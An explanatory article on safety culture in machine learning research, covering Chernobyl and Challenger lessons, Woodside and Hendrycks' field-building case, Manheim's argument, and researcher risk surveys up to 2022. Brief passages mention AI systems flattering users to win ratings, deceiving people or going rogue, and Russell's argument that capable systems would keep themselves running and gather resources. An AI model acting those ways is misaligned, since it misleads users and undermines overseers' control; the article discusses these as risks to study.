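# Safety culture among machine learning researchers as a target for AI safety work

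## What is safety culture, and who are the machine learning researchers in question?

Safety culture is the shared attitudes, norms and habits that determine how much weight a group gives to safety when it conflicts with speed, cost, prestige or other goals. The term comes from nuclear power and has spread to rail, spaceflight and other hazardous industries. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Around 2022, some people working on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, argued that the culture of machine learning researchers was one of the main things to change.

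### Chernobyl and the first definition

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of outside experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the accident later that year. The phrase spread before people agreed on its meaning. INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, as an overriding priority, the attention "warranted by their significance".

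INSAG divided safety culture into the framework that managers build from policies, budgets, training and rewards, and the response of the staff who work within it. The panel thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. Because attitudes can't be observed directly, and because INSAG expected every plant to reply that it already did everything described, it attached pages of questions with checkable answers. The questions covered whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available, how often production demands interrupt scheduled training, and whether managers can name a promotion that depended on someone's attitude to safety.

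INSAG's 1986 account of Chernobyl relied on Soviet experts who put nearly all the blame on the operators. Its revised account, IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. At the time of the accident, extra steam in the core sped up the chain reaction, which could then produce more steam. The emergency rods had a worse fault: when they dropped from their highest position, they briefly sped up the reaction in the lower core before suppressing it. Engineers had noticed this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had fixed it. Some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rules. INSAG still thought the operators had made poor decisions, but it now described a deficient safety culture across the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. It also stressed that the country had no strong, independent regulator.

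That revision is relevant whenever someone attributes a danger to culture. The first explanation, which blamed the people nearest the controls, was too narrow. But culture also explained only part of the danger, since better rods would have removed one hazard whatever anyone at the plant believed.

According to RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, there is no universal definition of safety culture, and the guide lists several competing ones, including "the way we do things around here". Still, in the foreword to IAEA's *INSAG 15*, the agency's director general Mohamed ElBaradei wrote that many industries had adopted the idea because engineered safeguards do little without a workforce that treats safety as a priority.

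### How careful people drift into danger

Three months before Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, engineers at the booster's manufacturer had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

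In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She found in the archives that managers had followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken them. She called the process behind the mistake the "normalization of deviance". The shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the seals, so the first eroded seal clearly departed from the specification. Engineers analysed it and decided that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and the shuttle flew again and returned safely. When erosion recurred, they took it as the joint behaving as expected. Each safe return then made somewhat worse damage seem acceptable.

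In *System Effects*, Vaughan added two conditions that kept the process going. One was a "culture of production", in which NASA's funding depended on meeting a launch schedule, so ambiguous problems did not justify a delay. The other was "structural secrecy", in which the officials who were supposed to catch errors relied on information from the project teams they were checking, so they could miss problems even if nobody hid anything.

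In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described the same sequence, with the range of acceptable damage stretching like "an elastic waistband". This supports Vaughan's theory less strongly than it seems to, because Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the relevant chapter. Stronger evidence comes from the years between the accidents. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers involved, rewrote its review procedures and promised to put safety ahead of schedule. Yet its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they oversaw, and budget cuts undid other reforms.

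### Attitudes, norms, incentives and practices

NASA's engineers cared about safety, but the shuttles still flew with known flaws. The word "culture" is too broad to explain how that can happen, so it helps to divide safety culture into four layers. The example here is a professor and ten students who have trained a language model and are about to put it online.

An *attitude* is what someone believes. For example, a student might think strangers could use her group's model to write convincing fraudulent emails. A *norm* governs what people can say without others thinking less of them, such as whether she can raise this concern at the weekly meeting without being dismissed as a crank. *Incentives* are the rewards people get for their work. The student needs papers to get a job, and a month spent looking for misuse probably won't produce one, while a month spent raising the model's test scores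 might. A *practice* is what the group does, including whether anyone tests the model for misuse before it goes online.

The layers don't always match. All ten students might have the same worry but keep quiet because each thinks the others don't. A group in which nobody worries might still run the tests because a funder insists. Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, recommended looking for such mismatches between what an organisation professes and what it does, because they help reveal the assumptions that drive behaviour.

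Definitions of safety culture differ on whether to include incentives. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define it as the attitudes and beliefs of the people who create a system, and they list a field's incentives as a separate factor. INSAG included rewards in the concept, writing that a well-run plant does not base bonuses on output alone. The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. A questionnaire can reveal attitudes, and perhaps norms, but learning about incentives and practices requires records of hiring, publication and conduct.

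### The research community around 2022

The machine learning research community consists of the people who publish at, review for and attend the field's main conferences, whether they work in universities or companies. Conferences serve the role in this field that journals serve in most sciences. The three most prestigious across the whole field are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

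The conferences had grown very quickly. According to NeurIPS's *2022 Fact Sheet* (2022), 1,354 people attended in 2010 and 15,530 registered in 2022, after a peak of 22,823 when the conference went online in 2020. The organisers listed 9,634 full submissions and 2,905 accepted papers for 2022, or about 30%. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2022 Venue Overview*, from a website that tallies conference data, lists 2,671 accepted out of 10,411, or about 26%. ICML was smaller and slightly more selective, accepting 1,233 of 5,630 papers, or about 22%, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview*.

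Other researchers, many of them authors themselves, choose the papers. Authors submit anonymously, several anonymous reviewers score each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the scores and recommends a decision. ICLR also posts the reviews publicly. In 2022 NeurIPS needed 10,406 reviewers and 742 area chairs. After experiments on its 2021 conference, NeurIPS reported that authors greatly overestimated their chances of acceptance and that separate committees disagreed about the same papers. A young researcher's career therefore depends on reviewers who often disagree.

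Research groups anywhere can compare their systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. The best-known benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat all earlier results on it by a wide margin with a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose settings adjust during training. Much of the field switched to neural networks soon afterwards, and NeurIPS gave the 2012 paper its Test of Time Award in 2022.

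Researchers move easily between universities and companies, and many work at both at once. Of the six general and programme chairs of NeurIPS 2022, five had a post at a company, and two of those five also had a university post. In 2004 about 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers who measured the shift, told MIT Sloan that academics were getting priced out. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry.

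AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual collection of statistics on the field, attributes 75% of AI publications in 2021 to educational institutions and 7% to companies. But industry produced 32 of the significant machine learning systems released in 2022, while universities produced three.

There is no membership list of machine learning researchers, but the low tens of thousands seems a fair guess for the number who regularly published at, reviewed for or attended machine learning conferences. The AI Index counted about 59,450 attendees at selected AI conferences in 2022, but that total includes robotics and other neighbouring subjects, and it counts people once for each conference they attended. NeurIPS alone had over 10,000 reviewers.

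### A community without an operator

A nuclear plant has an operating organisation with formal responsibility for safety, a manager to whom it delegates that responsibility, and a regulator. An airline similarly has one management and an aviation authority that can ground its aircraft. INSAG wrote that safety culture "flows down" from senior management, but machine learning as a field had no senior management. A professor could set rules for ten students, and a company could set them for its staff. Conference chairs controlled one year's programme, but researchers could post a rejected paper online the same afternoon. In 2022 a research group did not need a licence to train or publish a model.

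Machine learning researchers are also further than nuclear plant staff from the harm their work might cause. Plant staff work beside the reactor, rehearse for accidents, and use checklists for dangers that everyone on site recognises. Any harm from a machine learning paper may come years later, through a product someone else built, and researchers in 2022 did not agree on what the main dangers were.

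The nuclear comparison is still somewhat useful because INSAG also wrote about researchers. It asked whether they state the limits of their results, watch for misuse of their work, and have a way to get bad news to the people accountable for safety. Machine learning researchers could do the first two without anybody's permission. The third was harder because most papers had no operator accountable for safety. The nearest equivalents were the frontier companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Their research staff went to the same conferences as other machine learning researchers.

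### Language models and the vocabulary of AI risk

Large language models had made safety more important by 2022. These neural networks learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and they pick up abilities that nobody programmed individually. Researchers had mostly built a separate system for each task, but a single large language model could translate, summarise, answer questions and write code, and larger models did all of this better. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and cost roughly $50,000 to train by the AI Index's estimate. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion and cost about $8 million, which few university groups could pay. On 30 November 2022, while NeurIPS was meeting in New Orleans, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public try such a model.

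As AI systems became more general, the older problem of *alignment* became more pressing. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It is hard partly because designers usually train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want. For instance, a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to flatter them. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat alignment as one of four areas of safety research. The others are robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (detecting hazards) and systemic safety (which covers the wider setting in which people build and use AI).

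*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to take it seriously, though they acknowledged that many people think the probability is low. They argued that it should be treated differently from other risks because the loss would be permanent. Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Most technology eventually becomes reliable enough that further nines are unnecessary. When nobody could recover from a failure, each further nine still matters because it cuts the chance of losing everything by a factor of ten. People in nuclear power and spaceflight also learned much of what they know about safety culture by investigating accidents, which nobody could do after an existential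 catastrophe.

*Field-building* is work meant to increase the number, skill or standing of people in a research field, for example through courses, fellowships, workshops and prizes. In AI safety, it could mean training newcomers to do safety research full time, or making the subject respectable among machine learning researchers who would keep working on something else.

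## Why was the culture of the field thought to be a main lever?

In 2022 Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks published a series of online posts about how to reduce existential risk from AI. Hendrycks was finishing a PhD in machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley. Woodside and Hendrycks thought AI safety researchers put too much effort into finding technical mechanisms and too little into the conditions under which people would use them. Those conditions include budgets, competition and regulation, but the two thought safety culture was likely to be among the most important.

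They also thought the field's safety culture was poor. They wrote that many machine learning researchers "roll their eyes" when asked about alignment or safety, and that anyone who went straight to the existential risks of superintelligent AI could suffer socially or even set the cause back. This was their impression, and they didn't say how many researchers it applied to. It is also more evidence of norms than of practices, because a researcher who rolls her eyes at talk of extinction might still test her models carefully.

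Their argument, together with what Hendrycks wrote elsewhere at about the same time, comes to four premises:

1. Developers adopt technical safety measures only where people care about safety.
2. The field of AI safety is too small for the amount of work it has to do.
3. A few top researchers will direct the most powerful AI systems, and most top researchers are unsympathetic to safety.
4. People can change the field's culture by supplying concrete safety problems and the money to work on them.

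If all four are true, field-building among ordinary machine learning researchers is a good way to make advanced AI safer.

### Do safety measures depend on people who care?

Woodside and Hendrycks thought the conditions for safety multiply together, so that neglecting one can waste the effort spent on the others. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a safety method has an 80% chance of working and developers have a 10% chance of using it. The chance that it helps is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. Perfecting the method only raises this to 10%, while raising the chance of use to 50% brings it to 40%. But purely technical work can also raise the chance of use, because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika note, designers are more likely to include a safety feature if it costs less.

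To argue that culture matters, Woodside and Hendrycks cited Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer who has worked on accident investigations in many industries, including the investigation of the shuttle Columbia accident. They quoted her as calling safety culture the most important factor "to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". The quotation comes from slides for a 2020 workshop, according to the references in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper.

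Leveson explained her view at more length in testimony after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, published in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*. She listed flaws in safety culture among the common factors in major accidents, and said that they sometimes extend to a whole industry. But she also said that an organisation's safety culture comes mainly from its leaders, and that management's commitment to safety is the most important difference between organisations with high and low accident rates. Her view supports the claim that culture matters, but it gives less support to the idea that a scattered research community could change its own culture, because machine learning as a field had no management.

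Research on companies that build AI partly supports the premise. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) examined AI products using a form of hazard analysis, a way of working out in advance how a system could cause harm. In one scenario, a product gets a badly designed safety filter because the analyst has no time to review the data before launch. The study concluded that a company can't adopt the method properly unless it values safety and is willing to pay for it.

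Companies that adopt hazard analysis may still get little from it. In interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer staff. Other interviewees described cultures that helped, including one with a form of bonus for employees who had documented a hazard that later came to light.

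Developers sometimes adopt safety measures without caring about safety. For example, Leveson's testimony describes how children were suffocating in unused refrigerators while manufacturers insisted that they couldn't afford safer latches. After the Refrigerator Safety Act of 1956 forced them to change, they switched to magnetic latches, which were cheaper and more reliable. Caring about safety isn't always enough either. Engineers at the company that made Challenger's boosters warned against launching, but the shuttle flew anyway.

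*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, similarly argues that a safety culture makes it more acceptable for staff to raise a concern or refuse to go on, but that the effect depends on who has authority and what the organisation rewards. In one of its examples, engineers who keep large websites running get managers to agree in advance on how much downtime is tolerable. Once a service exceeds that amount, the company delays new features. Managers can usually overrule this, but the arrangement is designed to discourage them from doing so.

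Laws and prior commitments, as well as culture, can influence how researchers behave. But few such constraints applied to machine learning researchers in 2022, so their own attitudes and norms mattered more than they would have in a heavily regulated industry.

### Was the safety field too small?

In a commentary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks wrote that over one third of the machine learning research community should work on safety. If the community numbered in the low tens of thousands, that would mean at least several thousand people. The figure was an aspiration, and he didn't base it on an estimate of the work required. Hendrycks thought safer systems would come from many small improvements, which a handful of researchers worried about extinction could not produce alone. He also expected a larger safety community to make safety methods cheaper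 and developers more willing to adopt them.

The size of the field depends on what counts as safety research. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* summarises a review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023. The reviewers found a large literature that had grown steadily since 2016. Most of it was about engineering problems and cybersecurity, and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction.

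In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) rated twelve research problems by how neglected they were. They placed adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a system, among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They found few papers on using machine learning for cyber defence or on preventing the unintended consequences of an AI system's goals. They expected a large research effort to achieve a lot on cyber defence but not on unintended consequences, so a shortage of papers did not always mean that more researchers would help.

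The safety field can grow without the safety culture improving. A third of researchers could specialise in safety, for example, while the other two thirds ignored everything they published. Hendrycks's commentary covers both aims, since he wanted the whole community to take AI at least as seriously as people take nuclear power plant safety.

### Would a few researchers direct the strongest systems?

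Woodside and Hendrycks expected experiments on the most advanced systems to become extraordinarily expensive, leaving very few people to decide what research to do on them. Nobody could know who those people would be, but they might include any of the top researchers of 2022. Woodside and Hendrycks therefore wanted to win over more of the top researchers, including those in China, and to train people who already cared about safety to become top researchers too.

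Woodside and Hendrycks didn't think money would be enough to get top researchers to work on safety. Of three pioneers of modern neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun held university posts alongside their jobs at Google and Meta, and Yoshua Bengio worked only in academia. All three could presumably have earned more by working full-time for companies. Woodside and Hendrycks thought such people cared more about whether a problem was interesting than about money. They also thought top researchers would dismiss warnings from anyone who complained a lot about the field and had contributed little to it.

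AI development was becoming concentrated, and companies already produced far more of the significant systems than universities did. This seems to weaken the case for trying to change the whole field, because if a few dozen people will make the decisions, persuading tens of thousands is a roundabout way to reach them.

Woodside and Hendrycks could reply that nobody knew which few dozen to persuade. Kroll and colleagues suggest another answer. Companies compete fiercely for AI developers, so leading experts can choose where to work, and some move because they think a company is or isn't serious about safety. Researchers who don't direct any work can therefore still put pressure on the people who do. This only works if enough researchers care about safety, which depends on the culture of the field.

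The claim that most top researchers were unsympathetic is harder to assess because Woodside and Hendrycks gave no figures for it. The premise also rests on the assumption that researchers, not the executives who employ them, would decide how companies build and release their systems. Critics later emphasized this assumption.

### Can a supply of problems change a culture?

According to Woodside and Hendrycks, the main obstacle to cultural change was a lack of interesting, "shovel-ready" safety tasks and the money to pay people to do them. They thought trying to make safety a norm straight away was unrealistic. Researchers first needed clearly defined problems and ways to measure progress, so that they knew what safety work looked like. Funding, workshops and prizes could then make the work easy to take up, and several such programmes soon followed.

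Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that a good benchmark might turn a vague aim into a specific task on which many research groups can compete, and that as the papers build up, people might come to see the concern behind them as normal. The student who worried about fraudulent emails, for example, needed papers to get a job. A respected benchmark for detecting misuse would let her publish work on that worry, so her incentives would change before anyone else in her group had changed their mind.

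Research on other industries gives this some support. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) wrote that it is hard to change adults' attitudes by direct persuasion, but that acting a certain way can lead people to think that way. This favours giving researchers safety problems to work on rather than lectures. However, Reason had in mind actions that an organisation shapes through its own controls. A plant manager can make everyone follow a checklist, but a researcher can ignore a benchmark she finds dull.

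Other writers on safety are more pessimistic about changing culture. Andrew Hopkins, in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, argues that oil and gas companies waste resources on campaigns to change front-line workers' attitudes, and that improvement has to come from the top. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on Safety Culture*, describe the view that all members of an organisation create its culture together, so managers who try to change it quickly will probably fail. This second warning applies less to Woodside and Hendrycks than the first, because they weren't proposing a quick campaign by managers.

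An organization's measure of success can also replace its purpose. James Reason gives the example of the Royal Navy in the late nineteenth century. Britain was not fighting any major power, so the navy's main job was to look impressive, and officers won promotion by having the shiniest ships. Crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight.

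Woodside and Hendrycks worried that researchers who took up AI safety problems because they found them interesting might drift towards whatever was easiest to publish. They thought people motivated by existential risk would therefore have to keep checking that the work was still relevant.

Hendrycks and Mazeika were especially concerned about *capabilities externalities*, which are gains in a system's general ability that come as a side effect of safety research. For example, a researcher might make a language model more truthful mostly by making it more accurate. The model would score better on a safety test, but it would also be more capable, which could make it more dangerous in other ways. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure each method's effect on general ability as well as on safety. In their example, more accurate image classifiers also tended to be better at noticing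 unfamiliar images, but some methods improved this skill with little effect on accuracy. This showed that safety could be improved separately from general ability, at least for that problem. Such measurements would help identify safety research that mainly advances capabilities, but not research that does no harm but doesn't improve safety.

### Presenting safety as ordinary engineering

People who accepted the argument about culture still had to decide what to tell other researchers. One option was to present safety as a normal part of engineering and say little about extinction. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* took this approach. Researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI wrote it for the machine learning community.

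Hendrycks and colleagues wanted machine learning to create a culture in which people took it for granted that its systems should be safe. They pointed out that nobody asks engineers for "safe bridges", because people already assume that a bridge should be safe. Unsafe machine learning systems, they wrote, could cost lives in medicine, on roads and in military command centres. They used the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people, to argue that competition leads companies to take shortcuts. They also argued for starting early, because the designers of the internet didn't have security in mind and decades of patches have not made it secure.

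They supported the claim about starting early with an estimate that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety occur early in its development. The estimate comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft for the US Department of Defense. It may not apply well to machine learning models, since retraining a model is far easier than redesigning an aircraft. It is more plausible for the habits of a research field, which are harder to replace than any particular model.

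Hendrycks gave his reasons for this approach in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought most academics and many industry researchers would not consider work solely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, so such work would attract too few people in time. He also thought that if researchers would not deal with existing risks, they would be even less likely to deal with unfamiliar ones. He preferred winning them over with interesting problems and prestige to using philosophical arguments about alignment. He also told existing safety researchers to stop sneering at people whose work was useful for both present and future systems.

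So the paper avoided the term "AGI" and only hinted at existential risk, sometimes with the phrase "permanent catastrophe". In the commentary, Hendrycks listed how each problem related to existential risk. For instance, the paper presents anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or behaviour) as a way to warn operators and catch malicious users. In the commentary, he also called it an indispensable tool for detecting AI systems that deceive people or go rogue.

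The approach lets a researcher work on anomaly detection without first accepting a controversial claim about the future. But it could also produce many safety papers and very little concern about catastrophe. The literature that Tech Policy Press described roughly fits this pattern, though the pattern had several causes and doesn't show that the framing failed. The approach could also damage trust, because Hendrycks explained his motives publicly but mostly to people who already shared them, and other researchers might have felt misled when they found out.

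### Arguing openly about extreme risk

The other option was to discuss the extreme risks directly, which Hendrycks also did less than a year later in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). He and Mazeika wrote that the wish to reduce existential risk motivated much AI safety research, but that the literature had no careful discussion of that risk. They described eight speculative hazards, including AI weapons, deception by AI systems, and people becoming so dependent on machines that they can no longer govern themselves. They also provided a worksheet for explaining how a paper might affect existential risk.

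Hendrycks and Mazeika still wrote cautiously, calling the hazards speculative and borrowing much of their vocabulary from established safety engineering. Discussing the hazards openly was useful because researchers can't check whether a project reduces a risk that nobody will describe.

Jacob Steinhardt, another author of *Unsolved Problems*, tried to persuade machine learning researchers with evidence from their own field. His 2022 series *More Is Different for AI* distinguished two ways to think about risk, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. The Engineering approach starts from past and present systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The Philosophy approach considers very advanced systems, often through thought experiments such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that tries to make paperclips at any cost. Steinhardt wrote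 that the median machine learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for the Philosophy approach.

His argument was that Engineering, if people take it seriously, gives them a reason to listen to Philosophy:

- Machine learning systems have often changed in kind as they grew. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic, for example, though nobody had trained them specifically to do it.
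- Future systems will therefore probably differ from present ones in ways that researchers can't predict just by extending current trends.
- Some of their failures may not occur in any existing system, and may then appear too quickly for researchers to wait and see.
- Thought experiments are one of the few ways to consider such failures beforehand, so they deserve real weight.

Steinhardt agreed only partly with the Philosophy view. He thought its supporters underrated data, and that good experiments on current systems could reveal a surprising amount about future ones.

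One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from Engineering, and asked whether Philosophy had ever made better predictions. A reply under *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the second post in the series, said that each approach had strengths. It put the default in machine learning at 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommended something closer to an even split. The objection is a good one, because unpredictable changes in systems are a reason to distrust simple extrapolation but don't show that thought experiments identify the right dangers.

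The main risk of speaking openly about existential risk was that researchers would stop listening. Woodside and Hendrycks said that top researchers might associate the topic with sensational news stories and prophecies of doom. They also worried about critics who thought that AI safety distracted from bias and unfairness in existing systems. This sort of opposition has lasted. Kroll and colleagues, for example, take safety culture seriously but reject questions about existential risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think divert attention from how real systems cause harm.

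Even *Unsolved Problems*, which only hinted at existential risk, drew some of that criticism. Kroll and colleagues include it among works that they say often wrongly treat AI as so new that safety has to start from scratch. This is somewhat unfair, because the paper drew lessons from nuclear power and aviation, but it did argue that existing software safety methods would not carry over to machine learning.

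Presenting AI safety as ordinary engineering was probably the better way to introduce it to most researchers in 2022, given how they reacted to talk of extinction. But this approach was less suited to building agreement about which dangers mattered most.

### Manheim's case that culture will not arise by itself

That lack of agreement is central to a 2023 preprint by David Manheim, who argued that AI needs a safety culture but is unlikely to develop one unaided. Like Woodside and Hendrycks, he thought that most safety measures turn into box-ticking when people don't care about safety. Car companies have cheated on emissions tests, for example, and fraudulent companies have passed audits. But a safety culture usually requires people to agree about the risks, and people working on AI did not.

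Manheim also thought AI lacked the daily contact with danger that sustains safety culture in a nuclear plant, and that few AI risks suit the checklists and drills that such plants rely on. The field had inherited its habits from academia, where few people thought about the risks of their work, and from technology start-ups, which prized speed.

Woodside and Hendrycks emphasised research problems, while Manheim emphasised routines that companies could adopt. These included structured attempts to identify future risks, audits, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. He hoped such routines could do for AI what drills do for a nuclear plant, but thought they would need real commitment from industry leaders. He thought audits would be most useful after a company had decided to put safety first, and that until then their main value might be to make it common knowledge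 that the company was unsafe.

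## What did researchers say about risk in the surveys up to 2022?

There were four main surveys of machine learning researchers between 2016 and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They suggest that most researchers came to support more safety research, but disagreed enormously about how likely advanced AI was to end in disaster. The surveys are a better guide to what the wider field believed than Woodside and Hendrycks' own impression that many researchers roll their eyes at safety.

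### The 2016 baseline

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. They wrote to 1,634 authors and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, because people with strong views on it might otherwise have been more likely to reply.

Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as work that aims mainly to minimise the risks of AI, not to make it more capable. Their examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, and finding policies that maximise the public benefits of AI. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give such research more priority and 12% wanted it to give less. Most of the others were happy with the existing level.

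A researcher could want more of this research without worrying about extinction. But Grace and colleagues also showed people an argument from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous:

- The goal that designers give an AI system may not match human values, which are very hard to specify.
- Any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.
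- A system that optimises for some things will often push other things to extremes, including things that people care about.

Russell compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. About 70% of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only 8% more valuable. Many researchers apparently accepted the argument but thought the work could wait. Their forecasts may help explain this, since in aggregate they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years.

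The respondents also estimated how such machines would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

### Familiarity, priority and trust in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019. Most had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and the rest had answered the 2016 survey. Of those contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the new survey, and 284 of them received the questions about AI safety.

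Those 284 people rated their familiarity with AI safety research from 0 (had never heard of it) to 4 (knew it well and might have worked on it). Only 3% chose 0, while 15% chose 4. The most common answer was 2. AI safety was therefore not obscure to the respondents, but Zhang and colleagues had described it broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who had studied how to protect image classifiers from hostile inputs could honestly choose 4 without having thought about existential risk.

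In the same group, 68% wanted AI safety research to have more priority, and only 5% wanted it to have less. Support was about 20 percentage points higher than in 2016, but some of the increase might have come from a change in the survey's definition of safety research, which no longer included existential risk research among its examples in 2019. People who knew more about safety research were only slightly more supportive of it. Each extra step on the familiarity scale was associated with an increase of about 0.1 points on the five-point priority scale.

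Researchers supported safety research in general, but they rated alignment below several other problems. Zhang and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years. Researchers gave an average of 2.35 to making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. They gave higher scores to preventing bias in criminal justice (2.59), making autonomous vehicles safe (2.58) and preventing critical failures, such as a regional power cut lasting several days (2.57). In a 2018 survey, the American public gave alignment 2.55, so researchers seemed slightly less concerned about it than the public.

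Researchers also rated how much they would trust different organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations scored highest with an average of 2.12, followed by intergovernmental research organisations (2.08) and the European Union (1.98). OpenAI was the most trusted company at 1.50, ahead of Microsoft (1.43), DeepMind (1.37) and Google (1.35). Facebook scored only 0.58, about the same as the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu. Researchers working in the US gave the American military 0.73, less than half what the American public gave it.

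OpenAI's score is halfway between "not too much trust" and "a fair amount of trust". Researchers thus had only moderate confidence in the companies building the most capable systems, and much more in organisations with little control over those systems. This suggests they would have welcomed some outside check on the companies.

Some researchers (31%) said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. A majority (59%) agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss ethics before publishing work that might do harm. These answers go further than general concern, but they still only describe what people say they would do or would like to happen.

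*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) separately reports the forecasts from the same project. Among the 373 people who answered the question about AI's long-run impact, the median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome, down from 5% in 2016. But most of the 2019 respondents were imagining less capable machines, which could beat the typical paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks but not necessarily at everything. Overall, researchers were about as optimistic as they had been three years earlier.

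### The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) allows a more direct comparison with 2016, because almost all of its questions were identical to those in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI might develop, and some of its staff had worked on the 2016 survey. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, it received 738 responses (a 17% response rate), some of them partial. Each person got a random selection of the questions.

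For the question about AI's long-run impact, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good, such as much greater human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as extinction. The table compares their answers with those from the earlier surveys.

| Outcome | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
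|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The medians in each column don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for a single outcome, and different people may have given them.

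The median respondent, the one in the middle when all are ranked from least to most worried, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, the same as in 2016. This does not mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe, as people sometimes assume.

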